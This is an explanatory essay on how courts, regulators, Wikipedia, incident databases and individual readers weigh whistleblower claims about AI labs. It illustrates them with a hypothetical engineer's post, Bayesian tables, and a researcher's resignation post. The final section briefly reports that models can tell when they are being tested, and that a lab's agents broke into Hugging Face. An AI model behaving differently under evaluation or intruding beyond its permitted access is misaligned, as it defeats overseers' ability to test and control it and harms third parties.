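A shareholder who sues Northgate and wants to show the post to a jury must first authenticate it under Federal Rule of Evidence 901. That means producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the post is what the shareholder claims it is. A screenshot may not be enough to show that the engineer wrote the post, because anyone could open an account in her name. She could settle the question by testifying that she wrote it. Otherwise, the shareholder could use account records from X or details in the post that few other people knew.

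In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), prosecutors used a profile page from VK, a Russian social network, to link a defendant to an email address. The page had his name and photograph, but an appeals court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he had created the page.

Authentication shows only where the post came from. The shareholder must also overcome the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes a statement made outside the courtroom if someone offers it to prove the facts it describes. The jury cannot watch the person who wrote the post answer questions about it.

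*Rule 801* of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for employees, whose statements can count against their employer if made "on a matter within the scope of that relationship and while it existed". *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, a chapter of a legal treatise, gives the example of a company's truck driver who hits a car and then apologises for having been drinking. Many courts once excluded such an apology because the driver had no authority to speak for the company, but the modern rule lets the jury hear it.

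The engineer's post fails because she wrote it after leaving. The usual reasoning is that employees know their own work and have an incentive to avoid false statements that damage the company paying them. Former employees may know just as much, but they no longer have that incentive, and some have a grudge.

Korbak criticised OpenAI on X on 11 September 2026, three weeks before it dismissed him. Anything in that post about his own safety work could probably be used as evidence against OpenAI in court because he still worked there, but his posts after the dismissal probably could not. Altman's admission on X that OpenAI's exit papers had mentioned cancelling equity could also be used against the company, because he was its chief executive when he wrote it.

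Witnesses normally need personal knowledge of what they describe, but many courts admit an employee's statement without proof of such knowledge. The American Bar Association journal article *Gossiping Agents* (2013) points out that this more liberal approach seems to conflict with the personal-knowledge requirement. A jury could therefore hear a current employee's second-hand remark but not a former employee's eyewitness post.

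The engineer can avoid most of these problems by testifying. She can describe Reyes's instruction from memory, and the instruction can count against Northgate because Reyes gave it as part of his job. She might also be able to repeat what her colleague told her about the board, if he still worked there when he told her and the subject was part of his job.

The post also has uses whether or not it is true. If the model later helped someone make a weapon, the post could show that Northgate had received a public warning.

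### What an oath and cross-examination add

A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something important commits the crime of perjury, as FindLaw's *Why Journalists' Confidential Sources Deserve More Legal Protection* notes of sources whom lawyers question in a lawsuit. Perjury law doesn't cover posts on X, so inventing a claim is riskier in sworn testimony, but the oath does little to prevent honest mistakes.

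Cross-examination is better at exposing mistakes. Northgate's lawyer could ask the engineer whether Reyes said "cut the test" or "finish it in four days", and whether new software had made a shorter test just as thorough. The lawyer could also present documents she had never seen. If her account survived cross-examination, it would be much stronger evidence than the post.

In *Campo v. Sears Holdings* (2010), investors relied on unnamed former employees, whom the trial judge ordered to answer questions under oath. The former employees did not know whether the executives had read the internal reports at the centre of the case. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. *Scrutiny of Confidential Witnesses Endorsed in Securities Fraud Complaint* (Vizcarrondo, Kleinhaus and Goldin, 2010) reports that the court also questioned the use of anonymous sources.

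Courts rarely test witnesses early in a case. Bloomberg Government's *Negating Former Employees’ Confidential Witness Testimony* reports that judges are reluctant at that stage even to consider signed statements from witnesses who take back what a complaint attributed to them.

### Unnamed former employees in securities cases

American investors who sue over securities fraud must convince a judge that they have a serious case before they can demand the company's documents. Since 1995, federal law has required them to state facts that create a "strong inference" that executives meant to deceive or were reckless. Without those documents, investors' lawyers often rely on interviews with former employees, whom they describe but do not name. Once an AI lab goes public, investors who think it lied about its safety tests are likely to rely on former employees too.

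Courts have had to decide when to believe unnamed insiders. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), a case about unsold stock at the clothing company AnnTaylor, the Second Circuit held that investors need not name their sources if documents or other facts adequately support their claims. Otherwise, they must describe each source well enough to show that someone in that position would probably have the information. The court feared that a general duty to name sources would deter informants and expose them to retaliation.

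The Ninth Circuit applied this test strictly in *Zucco Partners v. Digimarc Corp* (2009). Investors accused Digimarc of manipulating its accounts. They described the jobs of all six of their unnamed witnesses in detail, but still lost.

Two of the witnesses had left before the period in question. Another had heard from an analyst that a company president had told staff to charge more of their time to certain projects, but could not identify the projects or the staff. The court called this triple hearsay. A fourth witness said one executive "had to have known" about the manipulation, which was only a guess about what the executive knew.

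One witness had first-hand knowledge, because managers had told this person to reprogram the time-recording software so that entries no longer needed a supervisor's approval. The court still found no strong evidence of fraud, because the finance department might have had an innocent reason for the change.

The Northgate engineer would be a stronger witness than most of these. She ran the tests, received the instruction herself, and can give the month and the number of days, and anyone can check the promise in the framework. But a judge would probably give little weight to her colleague's story about the board. Her knowledge of the instruction also does not show why Reyes gave it.

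Other judges are more suspicious of anonymity. In *Higginbotham v. Baxter International Inc*, Easterbrook (2007) wrote of five unnamed witnesses, "Perhaps they are lying. Perhaps they don't even exist." He held that courts should usually discount such witnesses steeply, because judges must compare the investors' explanation with innocent ones and cannot do so without knowing who is speaking. He added that hiding names at the start protects nobody, since the company will learn them later in the case.

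The first argument is strong, but the second is less convincing. Many cases end before the company can demand any names, and even a delay would help a source who still works in the industry.

The Boeing case that followed in 2013 supports Easterbrook's caution. The same court held that unnamed sources "require a heavy discount" (quoted in Securities Regulation Daily, 2018). The investors' main source had denied under oath most of what their complaint attributed to him. But discounted accounts still carry some weight. *5th Circ. Confidential Witness Ruling Is a Big Change*, by Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, reports that another appeals court has warned judges not to simply discard such witnesses.

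Whether courts accept former employees' accounts depends heavily on detail. In a case about whether NVIDIA had misled investors over its sales to cryptocurrency miners, Judge Fletcher found that the investors had adequately shown their unnamed witnesses' reliability and personal knowledge. In *Espy v. J2 Global*, most of what two former employees said either lacked that support or only criticised the company's management and pay structure. A court would probably treat an AI researcher's complaints the same way if they were only about a lab's culture.

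### How regulators sort tips

A tip must give a regulator a reason to spend staff time on it rather than on another tip. It does not have to prove anything, because the regulator can often demand documents itself.

Agencies generally first consider whether they have authority over the matter. The SEC could do little with the engineer's post unless Northgate had also misled investors, while California's Attorney General could investigate the broken promise under SB 53.

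Staff then look for something they can check. Under the SEC's reward rules, a useful tip is "sufficiently specific, credible, and timely" to make staff open an investigation. If the engineer supplied the test's start and end dates and the name of the launch file, an investigator would know what to request, but her remark that Reyes doesn't care who gets hurt wouldn't help with that.

Second-hand information is more useful to a regulator than to a court. The colleague's story about the board could lead an investigator to the board's minutes, even if a jury never heard it. SEC rules let whistleblowers claim a reward for information they learned from colleagues, provided it did not come from public sources, so someone who only forwarded the engineer's post would not normally qualify.

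The initial requirements for a retaliation complaint are also low. The Labor Department accepts a written complaint in any form, and its investigators can interview the employee to fill in missing information, as the Administrative Review Board explained. The investigators then decide whether the complaint justifies a full investigation.

When an agency opens a case, it has decided only that the tip deserves a closer look. If it doesn't open one, that is only weak evidence against the tip, because the matter may be outside its authority or its staff may be busy with other cases.

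### When a false post is defamatory

Northgate or Reyes might sue the engineer for defamation, which is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a company suing over a matter of public concern generally has to prove that the statement was false.

A defamation plaintiff must also prove fault, and the degree of fault depends on who is suing. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, public officials and public figures must show "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This means the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, whether or not they acted out of spite. A prominent AI lab would probably count as a public figure. Reyes might not, and private individuals usually need to prove only that the speaker was careless.

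The actual malice standard therefore protects a sincere speaker more than the reasonable belief test does. If an engineer honestly believed an unreasonable conclusion, she could lose her whistleblower protection but still defeat Northgate's defamation claim.

American law also protects opinion, but beginning a sentence with "I think" is not enough to protect it. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a factual claim that can be proved false. "I think Reyes faked the test results" would therefore not be safe. "He doesn't care who gets hurt" probably would be, because it is a loose judgement based on facts the post sets out.

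The sentence about the board is the riskiest because it accuses a named person of deceiving his superiors, and the engineer heard the claim only from a colleague. Someone who repeats a defamatory claim is generally as liable as the person who first made it, so writing "a colleague told me" would not protect her by itself.

English law is harder on speakers, who normally have to prove that what they said was true or establish another defence. The Defamation Act 2013 provides defences for honest opinion and for statements that speakers reasonably believed it was in the public interest to publish. It also requires a company that sues to show serious financial loss. But in either country, the truth of a post is no defence to a claim that it broke a confidentiality agreement.

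### What Wikipedia allows

Wikipedia editors look for a published source with a reputation for checking facts. They do not investigate whether a claim is true, so an engineer's post starts at a disadvantage however good her evidence is.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as of April 2024, classes social media posts as self-published, and editors mostly may not use them as sources. The policy makes an exception for established experts whose work in the same field has appeared in independent publications. Editors may also cite self-published material for modest statements about its author. An article about the engineer could cite her post for the fact that she had left Northgate, but not for what Reyes did.

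Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy bars editors from using self-published sources for claims about a living person other than the source's author, even if the author is an expert. Editors must also remove badly sourced accusations against living people immediately, without waiting for a discussion. Companies do not get the same protection, so an accusation against Reyes faces a stricter rule than the same accusation against Northgate. Beutler Ink argues against this difference in *Why Wikipedia Should Treat Company Articles More Like Biographies*.

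If several reputable newspapers covered the post, editors could describe it as an allegation. They would have to include any denial by Reyes, but might leave out his name because he is not well known. Under the policy, editors should watch for circular reporting, but they could still mistake five newspapers quoting the same post for five independent sources. Coverage in a Wikipedia article is therefore better evidence that an allegation attracted attention than that someone confirmed it.

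In 2025 Wikipedia editors agreed to rewrite the policy's explanation of self-publishing, according to *Latest news from Centralized discussions* (Bri, Smallbones and Soni, 2025). They mainly disagreed about material from organisations such as charities and governments. All three main definitions proposed in *Verifiability/SPS RfC* (Wikipedia, 2025) would still have counted an individual's post on X as self-published. The 2024 policy also counted press releases as self-published, so editors would give Northgate's denial on its own website no special trust.

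### Incident databases and safety ratings

AI incident databases record events in which AI caused or might have caused harm. An entry does not mean that anyone has verified the allegation.

The OECD runs a monitor that sorts news coverage into "incidents", where harm has happened, and "hazards", where it plausibly could. The OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* classifies warnings by current and former OpenAI staff as a hazard. The AI-written explanation for this classification relies on the experts' concern and their estimate of up to a 70% chance of catastrophe, and gives no independent reason to accept that estimate.

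The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, openly includes alleged harms, and its editors work mostly from press reports. It has a separate category for harms that have not yet occurred. The Northgate test might belong there because the post describes a danger but no injury.

Allegations can also affect safety ratings, though less visibly. The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers weigh the evidence as they like, so one reviewer might lower Northgate's grade because of the post while another ignored it. A reader who then cited the lower grade as support for the post would be counting the same evidence twice.

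### The Northgate post under each standard

| Standard | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief | Probably met for the shortened test, if she reported it before leaving | Her director told her directly, and she knew the framework's promise |
| Authentication | Easy to meet | She can testify that she wrote the post |
| Hearsay | The post probably cannot prove that Northgate cut the test | She wrote it after her employment ended |
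| Sworn testimony | Potentially strong | She can describe the instruction, and Northgate can question her about it |
| Unnamed witness in a securities complaint | Strong on the instruction, weak on the board and on motive | She had the right job and first-hand knowledge, but only of the instruction |
| Regulator's triage | Good enough to investigate, if it reaches the right agency | It names a test, a month and a written promise |
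| American defamation law | Low risk from Northgate, higher risk from Reyes | Reyes may need to prove only carelessness, and the claim about the board is second-hand |
| Wikipedia | Unusable by itself for claims about Northgate or Reyes | She published it herself |
| AI incident databases | Possible entry as a hazard or future harm, if the press covers it | It alleges a danger but no injury |
| Company safety ratings | Depends on the reviewer | Reviewers can give allegations as much weight as they choose |

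## Weighing a claim that cannot be checked

Suppose Northgate never releases its launch file, Reyes refuses to comment and no reporter can find anyone else who will talk. The engineer's claim that the lab cut its bioweapons test to four days may then remain unconfirmed for years. Some people still have to decide how much to believe it, such as a researcher who must answer a job offer from Northgate this month.

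Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much new evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim. It cannot make guesses reliable, but people who use it have to state each guess separately, so others can see which one they disagree with.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a claim with a 30% chance of being true has odds of 3 to 7. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule needs one multiplication:

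odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks, before seeing the post, that there is a 30% chance Northgate cut the test, which is odds of 3 to 7. The reader then learns that a named engineer who ran the tests says it did. Suppose also that someone in her position would have a 12% chance of posting this if it were true and a 2% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 12/2, or 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 18 to 7, or a probability of 18/25, which is 72%.

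The post is good evidence because far more engineers would make the accusation if it were true than if it were false, even though most would keep quiet either way.

Suppose a second tester, who has not spoken to the engineer, describes the four-day schedule from his own notes. If his account has a ratio of 4, the odds become 72 to 7, or about 91%. If he had instead mostly repeated what she told him, his ratio might be only 1.2, and the probability would rise to 76%. His ratio has to measure what his account adds to hers. For the same reason, several articles based on one post count as a single source.

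### When the assumptions change

All of these ratios are assumed, because nobody has measured how often AI engineers make true or false accusations. Trying different guesses would show how much the answer depends on them.

| Probability before the post | Ratio for the engineer | After her post | With an independent second witness (ratio 4) | With a witness who mostly repeats her (ratio 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
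| 10% | 6 | 40% | 73% | 44% |
| 30% | 2 | 46% | 77% | 51% |
| 30% | 6 | 72% | 91% | 76% |
| 30% | 10 | 81% | 94% | 84% |
| 50% | 6 | 86% | 96% | 88% |

Two readers who initially put the probability that a claim is true at 10% and 50% can read the same post, agree on how strongly it supports the claim, and still end up at 40% and 86%. If an independent witness then corroborates the claim, their estimates move much closer together, to 73% and 96%.

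A reader who can't defend a single ratio should try the lowest and highest that seem plausible. With a starting probability of 30%, ratios between 2 and 10 give a final probability between 46% and 81%. That range would justify asking Northgate hard questions before accepting a job there, but it wouldn't justify telling other people that the lab cut the test.

Each claim in the post also needs its own calculation. The engineer heard from a colleague that Reyes hid the change from the board, so the ratio for that claim might be 1.5. Starting again from 30%, the claim's probability would rise to only 39%.

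### Access, detail and admissions

Access usually matters most. The engineer ran the tests and says Reyes gave her the instruction directly. A salesperson at Northgate might repeat a false rumour about testing almost as readily as a true one, so the ratio for a salesperson's post would be close to 1.

Details make a claim more credible when others could easily disprove them if they were false. If the engineer names the day the test ended, Northgate or a former colleague could prove her wrong, so a liar would have reason to stay vague. Details that nobody could contradict, such as the look on Reyes's face, add much less credibility.

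A statement against the speaker's own interest also deserves extra weight. If the engineer admits that she signed the certificate for the shortened test, she damages her own reputation along with the lab's. People seldom falsely admit to misconduct, though a liar might confess to something small to seem candid.

### Motives and rewards

A motive lowers the ratio only if it raises the chance of a false accusation by a larger factor than the chance of a true one. Suppose Northgate had dismissed the engineer and she was angry. Her anger might double the chance that she would post a true claim, from 12% to 24%, and quadruple the chance that she would post a false one, from 2% to 8%. Her ratio would fall from 6 to 3, and the probability from 72% to 56%, so her post would be weaker evidence but would still count in favor of the claim. Grudges were common even among the well-known whistleblowers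 in Beri and Baker's sample.

Some motives need closer attention than others:

- **A rival employer:** An engineer who has joined a competitor may gain if Northgate loses customers. But few companies build frontier models, so a researcher who leaves one in disgust may well end up at another. The move should lower the ratio only a little unless the new employer helped to plan the disclosure.
- **A book or campaign:** Publishers and audiences reward a dramatic story. It helps to compare what the speaker said before signing a book contract with what they said afterwards. If the four-day test has become a two-day test, the earlier version is probably closer to the truth.
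- **Ideology:** An engineer who expects AI to cause human extinction may hear recklessness in a remark that a colleague would consider harmless. This should reduce trust in her account of Reyes's attitude more than in her account of the dates. A colleague who thinks such fears are silly may be just as biased the other way, and might not have noticed that a test was missing.

The best evidence on financial incentives comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare but 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the US government, and people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. The successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Yet Dyck and colleagues report that these rewards did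 not increase frivolous suits. One likely reason is that these rewards, unlike payments from a book contract, depend on the government recovering money, so a false accusation earns nothing.

Northgate has motives too. It could lose customers, investors and a lawsuit if people believe the engineer, and its current staff may own shares that would fall in value, so it would deny almost any serious accusation. If it would issue a general denial 90% of the time when the claim is true and 95% of the time when it is false, the ratio is about 0.95, and the denial lowers the reader's estimate only from 72% to 71%. A dated, specific denial is stronger evidence. If Northgate would risk one 20% of the time when the claim is true and 70% of the time when it is false, the ratio is about 0.29, and the estimate falls from 72% to 42%.

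### What a sacrifice can prove

A false claim may be a lie or an honest mistake. Giving up money in order to speak can be what economists call a costly signal, an act too expensive for most people to fake. That sacrifice makes a lie less likely but does much less to rule out a mistake.

Suppose the 2% chance that the engineer would post a false claim consists of a 1% chance of lying and a 1% chance of an honest mistake, such as not knowing that another team had finished the test. She then gives up shares worth $1 million, which no liar would do but honest people would do equally often whether they were right or mistaken. That leaves only the 1% chance of a mistake, so her ratio rises from 6 to 12 and the probability that her claim is true rises from 72% to 84%. If she gave up $10 million instead, the probability would still be 84%, because a larger sacrifice doesn't make an honest mistake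 less likely.

A sacrifice adds even less credibility to a claim that honest people often get wrong. Suppose the engineer says that Northgate's model is too dangerous to release. She might have a 12% chance of saying so if it is, and a 6% chance if it isn't, made up of 1% for lying and 5% for honest misjudgement. She is then twice as likely to make the claim if it is true, which takes a reader's confidence in it from 30% to 46%. Even a sacrifice that ruled out lying would raise that only to 51%.

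Kokotajlo made a sacrifice of this kind when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. He did so before making most of his criticisms, so his refusal does not show that any particular one is true, and his forecasts about AI need separate evidence.

Many people have made large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected its members to hand over their worldly possessions. It also taught in the 1980s that the world would end in 1997, according to *Academic Advocacy for New Religious Movements* (Beit-Hallahmi, 2025). The members who gave up their savings were presumably sincere, even though the prediction was false.

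If a speaker gave up nothing to come forward, that is weak evidence against them. A junior tester on a short contract may have no shares to give up, and a wealthy founder can lose a million dollars without much hardship.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave a lab and criticise it are a self-selected group. Staff who worry most about safety are more likely to resign, and those who resign angry are more likely to post. Some who stay are content, while others share the worries but think they can do more good inside, or need the job to keep a visa. Asking only former staff will therefore probably make a lab look worse than its average employee thinks it is, and asking only current staff, better.

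The weight of an accusation also depends on how many people could have made it. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and each has a 0.1% chance of publicly making an alarming but false accusation in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. An alarming accusation from "someone at the lab" is therefore very weak evidence of a real scandal. Even if a real scandal were certain to produce such an accusation, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 divided by 63, or about 1.6.

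The calculation changes if only the five people who ran a particular test could have made the accusation. If each has the same 0.1% chance of making a false accusation, the chance that at least one of them does is about 0.5%. With even a 10% chance that one of them would reveal a real problem, an accusation would be about 20 times as likely if the problem existed as if it didn't. Readers should therefore ask how many people could have made this specific claim, and be wary of a critic who has searched a large workforce for its most alarming story.

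Silence can also be evidence, depending on what keeps people quiet. Suppose a former tester who would know whether Northgate cut the test has said nothing. If he is free to talk, he might stay silent 60% of the time when the claim is true and 99% of the time when it is false. His silence then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.61, which lowers the probability of the claim from 72% to 61%. If a contract like OpenAI's old exit agreement threatens his equity, he might stay silent 95% of the time when the claim is true and still 99% of the time when it is false, so his silence would lower the probability only to 71%.

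### How often insiders are right

No study has counted how often AI whistleblowers turn out to be right. Research on other companies can help a little, but each of the main studies measures something slightly different.

Dyck and colleagues began with 2,171 American securities class actions from 1996 to 2004. They removed smaller and foreign companies, dismissed cases, settlements under $3 million and several other groups, which left 216 cases. They used press coverage, about 800 articles per case, to work out who had first exposed the problem. Someone other than the company's management did so in 152 cases. Employees exposed 17% of those 152, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%.

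These figures show that employees are important in exposing serious fraud. They do not show how often an employee's accusation is correct, because Dyck and colleagues removed the weak cases. In terms of Bayes' rule, the study helps estimate the chance that an insider speaks if the claim is true, but not the chance that one speaks if it is false. Strictly speaking, even the 216 frauds are allegations, since nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything.

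The main finding probably applies to AI labs, where insiders have an even greater advantage because outsiders get no equivalent of audited accounts for safety tests. But the researchers could roughly identify serious cases because securities fraud is illegal and can end in a large settlement. That method could miss a dangerous but lawful launch, which may never lead to a settlement.

Data from internal hotlines come closest to showing how often whistleblowers' claims prove correct. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, found that the median organisation substantiated 44% of its reports, meaning its investigators concluded the allegation was at least partly correct. The rate was 83% for reports of imminent threats to people, animals or property and 16%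 for reports of retaliation.

The gap between those two rates has several possible causes. Retaliation can be harder to prove than a threat, which often leaves physical evidence or witnesses, because it requires showing why a manager acted. An organisation that substantiates a retaliation report has to admit that it punished someone for speaking up. An unsubstantiated report may therefore be true, particularly when the accused organisation investigated itself.

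The 44% figure is mainly useful for rebutting the assumption that nearly all complaints are true or that nearly all are malicious. It is not the chance that an AI whistleblower is right, because most hotline reports concern matters such as rudeness at work, and people who go public are often those whose internal reports failed. Some of those reports failed because they were weak, and others because the company had something to hide. Starting from 44% and multiplying by the engineer's ratio would count her accusation twice, because the 44% already takes into account that somebody made a report.

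The number of complaints is also a poor guide to the number of problems. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies whose staff used the reporting system more had less legal trouble and tended to be older and more profitable, according to an article on the findings that NAVEX republished. Stubben and Welch conclude that a large number of reports can show that managers are trying to find problems early. But older, more profitable companies might be better run, so the reporting system may not be the reason they had less legal trouble.

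A lab with 40 safety reports a year is not necessarily more dangerous than a lab with four, because its staff may just trust the reporting channel more. That lesson seems safe to apply to AI labs if they start publishing the figures that AIWI has asked for. The link between more reports and fewer lawsuits is less certain to hold for them, because the leading labs are mostly young and several are still private.

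Employee reviews give a different kind of evidence. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) tested whether the wording of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers, could predict misconduct. Their data covered more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016 and a vocabulary of over 11,500 words, according to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*. They used an algorithm to match the words with violations that came to light later. Good Jobs First, whose violations database they used, reports that words such as "harass", "hostile", "favoritism" and "strict" were associated with higher risk. The measure gave at least a year's warning and tracked the misconduct at Wells Fargo, where staff had opened about two million fake accounts.

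Most of these reviewers were not accusing anyone of a crime. Their complaints were informative because they were numerous and written before the scandals broke. Reviews written afterwards are much weaker evidence, since *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* found that staff lower their ratings once misconduct becomes public.

The method could help a reader choose a starting probability for a company, but not decide whether one engineer is right about one test. It would work less well for AI labs because there are only a handful of them, some have few reviews, and regulators have recorded hardly any safety violations for an algorithm to learn from. A non-disparagement agreement would also remove some of the most critical reviews.

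### Should anyone distrust former members on principle?

Some people reject everything a former insider says because former insiders have reasons to be hostile. Sociologists of religion have argued for decades about whether to apply this rule to people who leave small or controversial religious groups. Scholars call those who publicly turn against the group apostates.

In the 1994 booklet *Apostates and New Religious Movements*, the Oxford sociologist Bryan Wilson argued that apostates need to explain why they joined a group they now condemn. He said they therefore present themselves as victims of manipulation and learn to tell an "atrocity story", which journalists reward. His example was Maria Monk, whose lurid tales of convent life in the nineteenth century turned out to be largely fictional. He concluded that neither a researcher nor a court could readily treat an apostate as a reliable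 source. *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) reports that the booklet was published by Scientology, which has many hostile former members. That is a reason to read it critically, though Wilson had made much the same argument in an academic book four years earlier.

Research on former members of a group called New Acropolis gives some support to his concern about selection. According to Bitter Winter, an online magazine sympathetic to new religions, 90% of those who had been in contact with anti-cult organisations considered the group a cult, compared with 10.3% of the others. The organisations may have changed people's opinions, or they may have attracted people who already held those opinions. Either way, a researcher who found interviewees only through such organisations would get a badly distorted picture, as would a reporter who found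 former AI staff only through groups that campaign against AI companies.

The psychologist Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi took the opposite side. In *Dear Colleagues*, a paper from the late 1990s, he accused scholars of new religions of trusting leaders and current members over everyone else. He listed groups that ended in disaster or scandal, including the People's Temple at Jonestown, the Branch Davidians and Aum Shinrikyo, and argued that in every case former members had been closer to the truth than the scholars.

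His list is strong evidence against ignoring former members, but it has the same limitation as the fraud study. He chose groups that had already turned out badly, so the accusations against them were likely to be right. To find out how often former members are reliable, he would also have needed to count the harmless groups that faced terrible accusations.

Kent and Swanson tested Wilson's rule on two legal disputes. One was a 1995 custody case in England involving the Family, a religious group formerly called the Children of God. The judge, Alan Ward, knew that several witnesses against the group were campaigning to destroy it, but tested their evidence instead of excluding it. One woman described sexual abuse during her childhood in the group. Ward thought she painted the group as black as she could, yet found that after "stripping away layers of blackness, the picture still remains black".

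He believed her partly because she gave many details, passed up chances to exaggerate and gave credit to a witness for the other side. Another hostile witness, the founder's granddaughter, described an exorcism so extreme that Ward began to doubt her. He later read the group's own transcript and found that she had understated it. He also caught several current members lying, including a couple who had presented someone else's house as their home in a video for an Australian court.

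The second dispute involved the Gentle Wind Project, an American group that sold "healing instruments". It sued two former members who had spent 17 years in the group and then criticised it online. A settlement let them keep their website, which is only weak evidence that they were right. But in a separate case brought by the state of Maine, the court found that the group's leaders had misrepresented the scientific testing of their products, as the critics had said.

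Kent and Swanson are not neutral, since other scholars had attacked Kent for relying on former members. They also chose the cases themselves. Two cases cannot show how often former members tell the truth, but they are enough to refute a rule that courts should never rely on them. Ward's approach is also better than automatic trust, because he found that one witness against the group had probably exaggerated, and he looked for evidence to corroborate another witness's account.

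Most former AI lab staff have left an employer rather than a faith, but Ward's tests would still work on the Northgate engineer. A reader could check whether she separates what she saw from what she heard, admits what the lab did well, and declines to accuse Reyes of things she doesn't know about. Her sentence about how little he cares would count against her on the last point, but it wouldn't discredit her account of the instruction.

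The experts who vouch for an organisation need the same scrutiny. Two American scholars flew to Tokyo in May 1995 to defend Aum Shinrikyo and told reporters that the group could not have produced the nerve gas. The group or its members paid for the trip, and the scholars did not know Japanese. Beit-Hallahmi believes they were sincere. An evaluator who depends on a lab for access and sees only the records it chooses to share could sincerely make the same mistake.

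## Jacob Coxon's resignation post, claim by claim

Jacob Coxon is a 27-year-old researcher who specialised in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on major projects including GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned.

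Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although a Fortune headline referred to what he saw in three years "at the lab". He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so most of what he knows first-hand concerns OpenAI, although the press mainly treated his resignation as a story about Anthropic.

### What he wrote

Coxon's central accusation was that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people and can build its own successors. He said that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of 2030, and that senior people admit to more fear in private than in public. In his account, many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they must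 win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

According to the Israeli news site Calcalist, which quoted the posts at length, Coxon thought the Hugging Face break-in had made it more feasible for American labs to agree to slow down. He also thought that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

The table sorts his main assertions into the four kinds of claim, including two that he added later.

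| Assertion | Kind of claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | What builders believe | Confirmed in part for some Anthropic staff; unknown for most others |
| Senior people are more afraid than they admit in public | What builders believe | Partly supported by one colleague's impression |
| The companies are racing and not acting responsibly | What companies do under competition | The race is well supported; the rest is a judgement |
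| Models can tell when someone is testing them (interview, September) | What he witnessed | Plausible, and colleagues could confirm it |
| AI writes most of the labs' code and staff no longer check it carefully (testimony, October) | What he witnessed | Unconfirmed, but company records could settle it |
| Humanity may soon lose control of AI | Forecast | Open |

### What people at the labs believe

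The best evidence for Coxon's claim came from a colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend). Hubinger replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger was reporting his own beliefs, and he did so while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

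Two other Anthropic safety researchers agreed with Coxon. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That supports Coxon's claim about senior staff, but Marks gave no figures, so this is one person's impression. Coxon had also suggested that leaders hide their fears, but he weakened that suggestion by telling *Time* that people need only look at "the public statements of the CEOs".

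Hubinger's estimate covers a longer period than Coxon's claim. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance would mean about 4% by the end of 2030. But Hubinger didn't say how the risk was spread over time, and put it at "greater than" 10%.

It is also unclear how many people share these beliefs. The three who agreed all work on safety, a field that attracts people who already worry about AI, and none could speak for OpenAI. Coxon's statement that many at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes is in tension with his broad claim about "the people building AI". Nathan Lambert, the former Meta researcher who had exposed the Llama 4 benchmark problem, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that a "substantial group" of lab employees hold views like Coxon's, but he was not sure they were a majority.

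Surveys don't settle the matter either. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) cites a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question specified a loss of control. The poll is four years old and did not single out staff at frontier labs. More than 1,300 lab employees signed the July 2026 petition on slowing AI development, but someone could sign it without expecting extinction. An anonymous survey at each lab, asking about one defined outcome by a set date, would be much better evidence.

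Coxon denied that AI companies talk about extinction as a "marketing stunt" to make their products seem powerful, and Hubinger's reply supports him. Hubinger also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", an admission that would be poor advertising for an AI company.

### What the companies do under competition

Few people dispute that the labs are racing. Marks wrote that developers continue despite the danger partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead. Nolan reported that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, less than two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

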